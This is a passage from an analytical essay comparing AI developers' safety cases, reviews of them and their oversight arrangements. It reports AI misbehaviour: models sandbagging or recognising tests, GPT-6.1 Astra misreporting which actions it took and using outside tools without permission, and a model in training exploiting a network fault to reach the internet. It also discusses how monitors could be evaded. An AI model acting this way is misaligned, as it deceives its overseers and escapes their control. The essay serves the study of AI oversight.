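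The human comparison is the weakest part of the stealth results. On two of the tasks, it came from only five people. In one of these, a customer support agent gains time by breaking rules when nobody is checking, and the people only narrowly beat the best models. Phuong and colleagues suspect that the real gap is larger, because the participants may have taken a long and complicated task less seriously than the models did. They may be right, but if the five people had been slightly more careless, the models could have had a third success.

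In another task, participants chose between two job applicants with help from an assistant. With a neutral assistant, or none, they almost always chose the better applicant. When the assistant secretly promoted the weaker applicant, they chose wrongly between 35% and 56% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro were already at least as good at misleading them as human researchers were. Some of the researchers lied and got caught, while the models tended to reframe the facts.

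In 50 attempts, no model made the user miss the meeting without being detected. Most of them found the crucial email, and two worked out that they should delete it, but none faked a reply or cleaned up the log. By the zero-failure formula, this result is consistent with a success rate of up to 5.8%. A model with that rate would have about a 70% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. But this probably overstates the danger, since a model that got caught the first time might not get 19 more attempts.

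Phuong and colleagues state their confidence in words, writing that a model that does not succeed on the tests is "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming in real deployment. The phrase does not specify how much of the remaining doubt comes from the tests and how much from the comparison with employees.

### Six reviewers and four person-months

In April 2026, six outside reviewers published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The review took roughly four person-months, with each reviewer spending about a day a week on it for three months. The reviewers praised the case for its unusually explicit structure and for stating some of its possible defeaters. They also praised DeepMind for publishing the tests, but found problems at almost every step of the case.

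Some of the problems were ambiguities in the claim. DeepMind did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. The paper didn't make clear whether the safety case covered just the language model or also the tools, memory and other software around it. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. These details matter because a model with long-term memory and privileged tools may do things that the tested version could not.

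The claim also needs an expiry date. DeepMind's argument depends on the model lacking certain abilities, including situational awareness, which DeepMind is working to increase because it makes models more useful. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to state in the safety case what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

They then used two accidents to argue against the first premise. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, somebody with access to a sensitive system made one bad change and the ordinary controls failed, so no stealth was required.

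Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so only CrowdStrike is a clear counterexample to the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The CrowdStrike example seriously weakens the first premise, even though DeepMind could reply that accidents are not scheming. A scheming model might need only to make one harmful change that looks like a mistake, and that seems to require much less stealth than the best 5% of people have. DeepMind had supported the premise with what the reviewers considered an intuitive analogy, without formal threat modelling or case studies.

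For the second premise, the reviewers separated what the tests measured from what DeepMind needed to show.

| Ability | Claim about the test tasks | Claim about deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Top human-level stealth | Moderate support | Weak support |
| Basic situational awareness | Moderate support | Weak support |

Support is weaker in the last column because the tests are narrow and the model may have different tools and more accumulated context in deployment. The reviewers also thought the five stealth tasks were not fully independent, so the score of 2 out of 5 provides less information than five independent results would.

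DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging either. This matters more in an argument about scheming than in most inability arguments, because a model good enough at scheming to be dangerous might also see a reason to fail the tests. Low scores can distinguish incompetent schemers from moderately competent ones, but the most competent might score low on purpose. The results are some evidence against sandbagging, because a model matched researchers at misleading job-selection panels, which would have been unwise if it were hiding a talent for deception. Training the model on correct demonstrations of the tasks and testing it again would give stronger evidence. DeepMind instead relied on better prompts for the Gemini models and reused those prompts for the other models.

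DeepMind listed several defeaters to its own safety case but said the case would still hold in the near future. It neither estimated the risk those defeaters left nor explained why that risk was acceptable. The reviewers responded that nobody can accept a residual risk while defeaters remain unresolved. They did not estimate their own confidence in the top-level claim because they considered the argument too incomplete for a figure to mean much. After four person-months of review, nobody has published an estimate of the chance that the claim is wrong.

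### How far to trust the reviewers

The review also has limits, because the team contacted DeepMind only to clarify the top-level claim beforehand and to let the company comment on a draft. The reviewers did not see any internal hazard analyses or descriptions of oversight that DeepMind may have had, so some of the work they found missing may have been done but not published. They say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents, instead of spending time on their own substitutes.

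The reviewers also judged DeepMind's paper by the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or had written it purely as research. They set out to show that the system was not safe, which is a good way to counter a developer's confirmation bias but may produce the opposite bias. Some of them were new to safety cases. Robin Bloomfield co-wrote the review, so it is partly a demonstration of his own method, Assurance 2.0. The finding that the case broke the method's rules, for instance by using an "or" where the notation doesn't allow one, matters less than the finding that the evidence isn't enough to support the claim.

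The objections to the first premise and to the missing evidence on sandbagging still stand despite this, since anyone can check them against DeepMind's paper. The reviewers say that the gaps reflect the state of the field. They also worry that criticism like theirs will discourage developers from publishing, which is a sensible worry, because a company can avoid a list of defeaters by publishing no argument.

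### Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic states its overall conclusion as a rating, which was "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. The change at least shows that the rating can get worse, which makes it more informative than one that stays the same whatever the company finds.

But the two words don't show how much worse. They also don't show whether the risk grew, which would call for stronger safeguards, or Anthropic only became less sure of it, which would call for better tests.

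Anthropic's plan to keep parallel arguments is a reasonable way to deal with doubtful evaluation passes as long as the arguments don't share a weakness, but a one-word rating can't show whether they do.

Anthropic has gone further with outside review than DeepMind did with its scheming case. METR reviewed a pilot risk report in 2025 and then, in March 2026, the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. DeepMind's reviewers describe METR's work as the closest to their own, and say that one difference was how little contact they themselves had with the developer. Opus 4.6 was difficult to review because its evaluation awareness meant that clean results on alignment tests could provide only limited evidence, however closely METR worked with the company.

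### OpenAI's guidelines for training

Many safety cases concern a model's release, but a model can do harm before then. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this goal an "aspirational north star" and says the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard to match, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

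Several of the guidelines address the sources of lucky passes. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains that people and AI agents should check the training data, and graders should penalise models that exploit faults in a test. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it. Developers should store agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them. They should also track how often a model recognises tests, and set thresholds above which work cannot go ahead.

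A blocking threshold is a stronger commitment than a warning in a system card. In Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning mentioned evaluation in more than 40% of samples. A threshold of 20%, for example, would have forced OpenAI to act on that result. But the threshold could become another test, which a model could pass just by no longer mentioning that it suspects it is being evaluated.

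According to thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI also wants staff to record dissents and imagine in advance how a run could go wrong. The research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist would each have to approve the run. Its other guidelines cover pausing a run, returning to an earlier version, finding the root causes of incidents and disclosing them publicly.

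Thezvi considers this a good list and thinks that following it fully would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice, but he doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He worries about relying on a list of risks, and would like the board and technical staff to have veto power too. He also wants an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up. Counting these attempts is especially useful for estimating rates. If a safeguard stops 99 of 100 attempts and the company counts only the one that gets through, it learns very little about how the model would behave if the safeguard failed.

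The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and describe what a case should contain. They are not a case for any particular model, so they contain no top-level claim whose confidence a reviewer could assess.

### The model that OpenAI held back

On the day it published the guidelines, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had and hadn't taken. It was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. The second fault is close to the one the coding company is testing for.

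OpenAI's tests stopped a flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which is some evidence in their favour, since a test that has never stopped a release might be one that any model would pass. It is less clear which standard the model failed. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users, but in November OpenAI listed it among the models it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

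OpenAI also hopes to train later GPT-6 models from the same base model with further reinforcement learning. If one of them passes the tests that GPT-6.1 failed, it will have done so after a repair, and OpenAI will need new tests to show that the fault is gone.

### Layers and stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the wider system, in which a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees and another before release. At every stage, OpenAI asks whether four layers of protection are together sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. During training, when the company is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Later it relies more on alignment and system-level controls.

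OpenAI says that if one layer fails, others can prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alarm. How much this reduces the risk depends on whether the layers fail independently. A model that hid its intentions well enough could pass an alignment test and evade a monitor that reads its reasoning, while strict isolation from the internet might still contain it. OpenAI partly allows for this by measuring monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

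Isolation has failed in practice. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the same document, reports that on 20 September a model in training used a fault in a network setting to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since described a "control room" that can cut off further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This shortens an incident but can't undo what the model did before the order.

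OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape their isolation. Each successful attack reveals a gap that engineers can close. Failed attacks are weaker evidence that the isolation works, since the models might be sandbagging.

The company writes that its new requirements give it "greater confidence", but it doesn't state how confident it was before, so a reviewer can learn little from the claim. Later, on 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building anything more powerful, beginning with evidence that they can reliably monitor the model. One measure of progress towards each limit would be perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts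 the next piece of text. Perplexity may help developers agree on how capable a model is, but they would still have to agree on how good the monitoring must be at each threshold, which is where a safety case would need its risk limit.

### Four claims for Apollo to assess

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations whose staff will work inside the company as "embedded assessors". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study models' internal activity during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

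Apollo has the task closest to reviewing a safety case. A team of six will spend four months assessing four claims, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes from the announcement:

1. Training did not incentivize subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

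The second and third claims treat an absence as evidence, and both depend heavily on the fourth. Suppose monitors flag no attempts in a million internal sessions. The 95% upper bound on the rate of attempts is about 3 in a million if the monitors catch every attempt, and about 6 in a million if they catch half. If subversive models can hide their reasoning and actions completely, there is no bound. Apollo should therefore settle the fourth claim first, or at least avoid giving a verdict on the third without it.

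The first claim offers a different kind of evidence, the record of what the model's training rewarded. A model that recognises tests can behave well in them, but it can't change that record. If the record shows bad incentives, that would be a reason to distrust even good test results. Good incentives are weaker evidence, because a model can learn something its developers never meant to reward.

Apollo will publish two reports and say which questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. However, Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, which is valuable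 because readers could not otherwise tell a refusal from a question nobody asked.

Critics think the access is too narrow. Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responds that there are no standards for embedded assessment yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

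Von Arx's strongest point is that employees help outsiders notice what they have missed. Apollo can use the documents it receives to test the four claims it has been given, but an employee might tell it about a fifth claim that nobody thought to write down. An employee with serious doubts may be unwilling to raise them through a process that starts by notifying the employer. Still, the arrangement gives Apollo training records and unreleased models, which DeepMind's reviewers never had.

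| Developer | Main published claim | Confidence | Doubtful passes | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The model can't cause severe harm by scheming | "Almost certainly" | Low bar for a dangerous success, but sandbagging not ruled out | Six reviewers with little contact |
| Anthropic | An overall risk rating, "low" for Opus 5.5 | The rating is a word | Parallel lines of argument | METR's reviews of two reports |
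| OpenAI | The layers of protection are sufficient at each stage | "Greater confidence" | Blocking thresholds for test recognition | Four embedded assessors, with reports to come |

DeepMind's claim is the easiest to criticise because it is the most precise. OpenAI is giving outsiders much more to examine, but it has not yet published an argument about a particular model as complete as DeepMind's.

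### The criticism from York

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without most of its methods. AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in nuclear power, aviation and other industries. The York team argues that this justification no longer applies if the researchers leave out the techniques those industries use.

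Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI safety cases begin when the model is finished. In older industries, a safety case grows out of risk assessment, in which engineers identify hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable, and control and monitor it throughout the system's life. DeepMind's reviewers found the same gap when they looked for published hazard analyses. Feakins and colleagues also object to dividing a model's life into separate cases, such as one for pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the others. They criticise the suggestion that arguments from a company's organisation and culture suit only less capable systems, because they think culture matters more as models become more powerful and harder to understand.

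Feakins and colleagues are less convincing about risk cases, which set out the case that a system is dangerous. Some AI researchers want reviewers to read these alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. But DeepMind's reviewers wrote three "counter-cases", which are much the same as risk cases, and found them useful for exposing weak assumptions. In one, the reviewers argued that testing the product can't justify deployment without evidence about the developer's processes and organisation, which is close to York's own position.

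Some AI researchers reject safety cases for different reasons. Ryan Greenblatt, as Feakins and colleagues report, thinks they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The York team replies that a safety case is meant to collect evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt's objection applies to cases written afterwards to confirm a decision. This is a good answer in principle, but a company under commercial pressure can write a case to confirm a decision and present it as the kind the York team describes, as happened with the Nimrod.

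OpenAI's remark about emergent complexity is the nearest thing to a developer's reply. It helps explain why AI safety cases depend so much on testing the finished model, but it doesn't justify leaving out evidence about training. OpenAI seems to agree, because it asks for reviews of data and graders, recorded dissents and approval by named executives in its guidelines. The guidelines don't cover deployment, however, so the York team could still object that the case covers only part of the model's lifecycle.

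York's argument from precedent also has a gap, because it relies on safety cases having worked in other industries. Sujan and colleagues found little beyond case studies and anecdotes to show that safety cases prevent accidents, so following the older methods more closely would not guarantee better results. A stronger reason to follow York's advice is that evidence from development can fail in different ways from a test. The coding company, for example, could examine whether training ever rewarded its agent for using a system without permission. Such a reward would be a warning sign of a problem that might not have appeared in 3,000 clean sessions.
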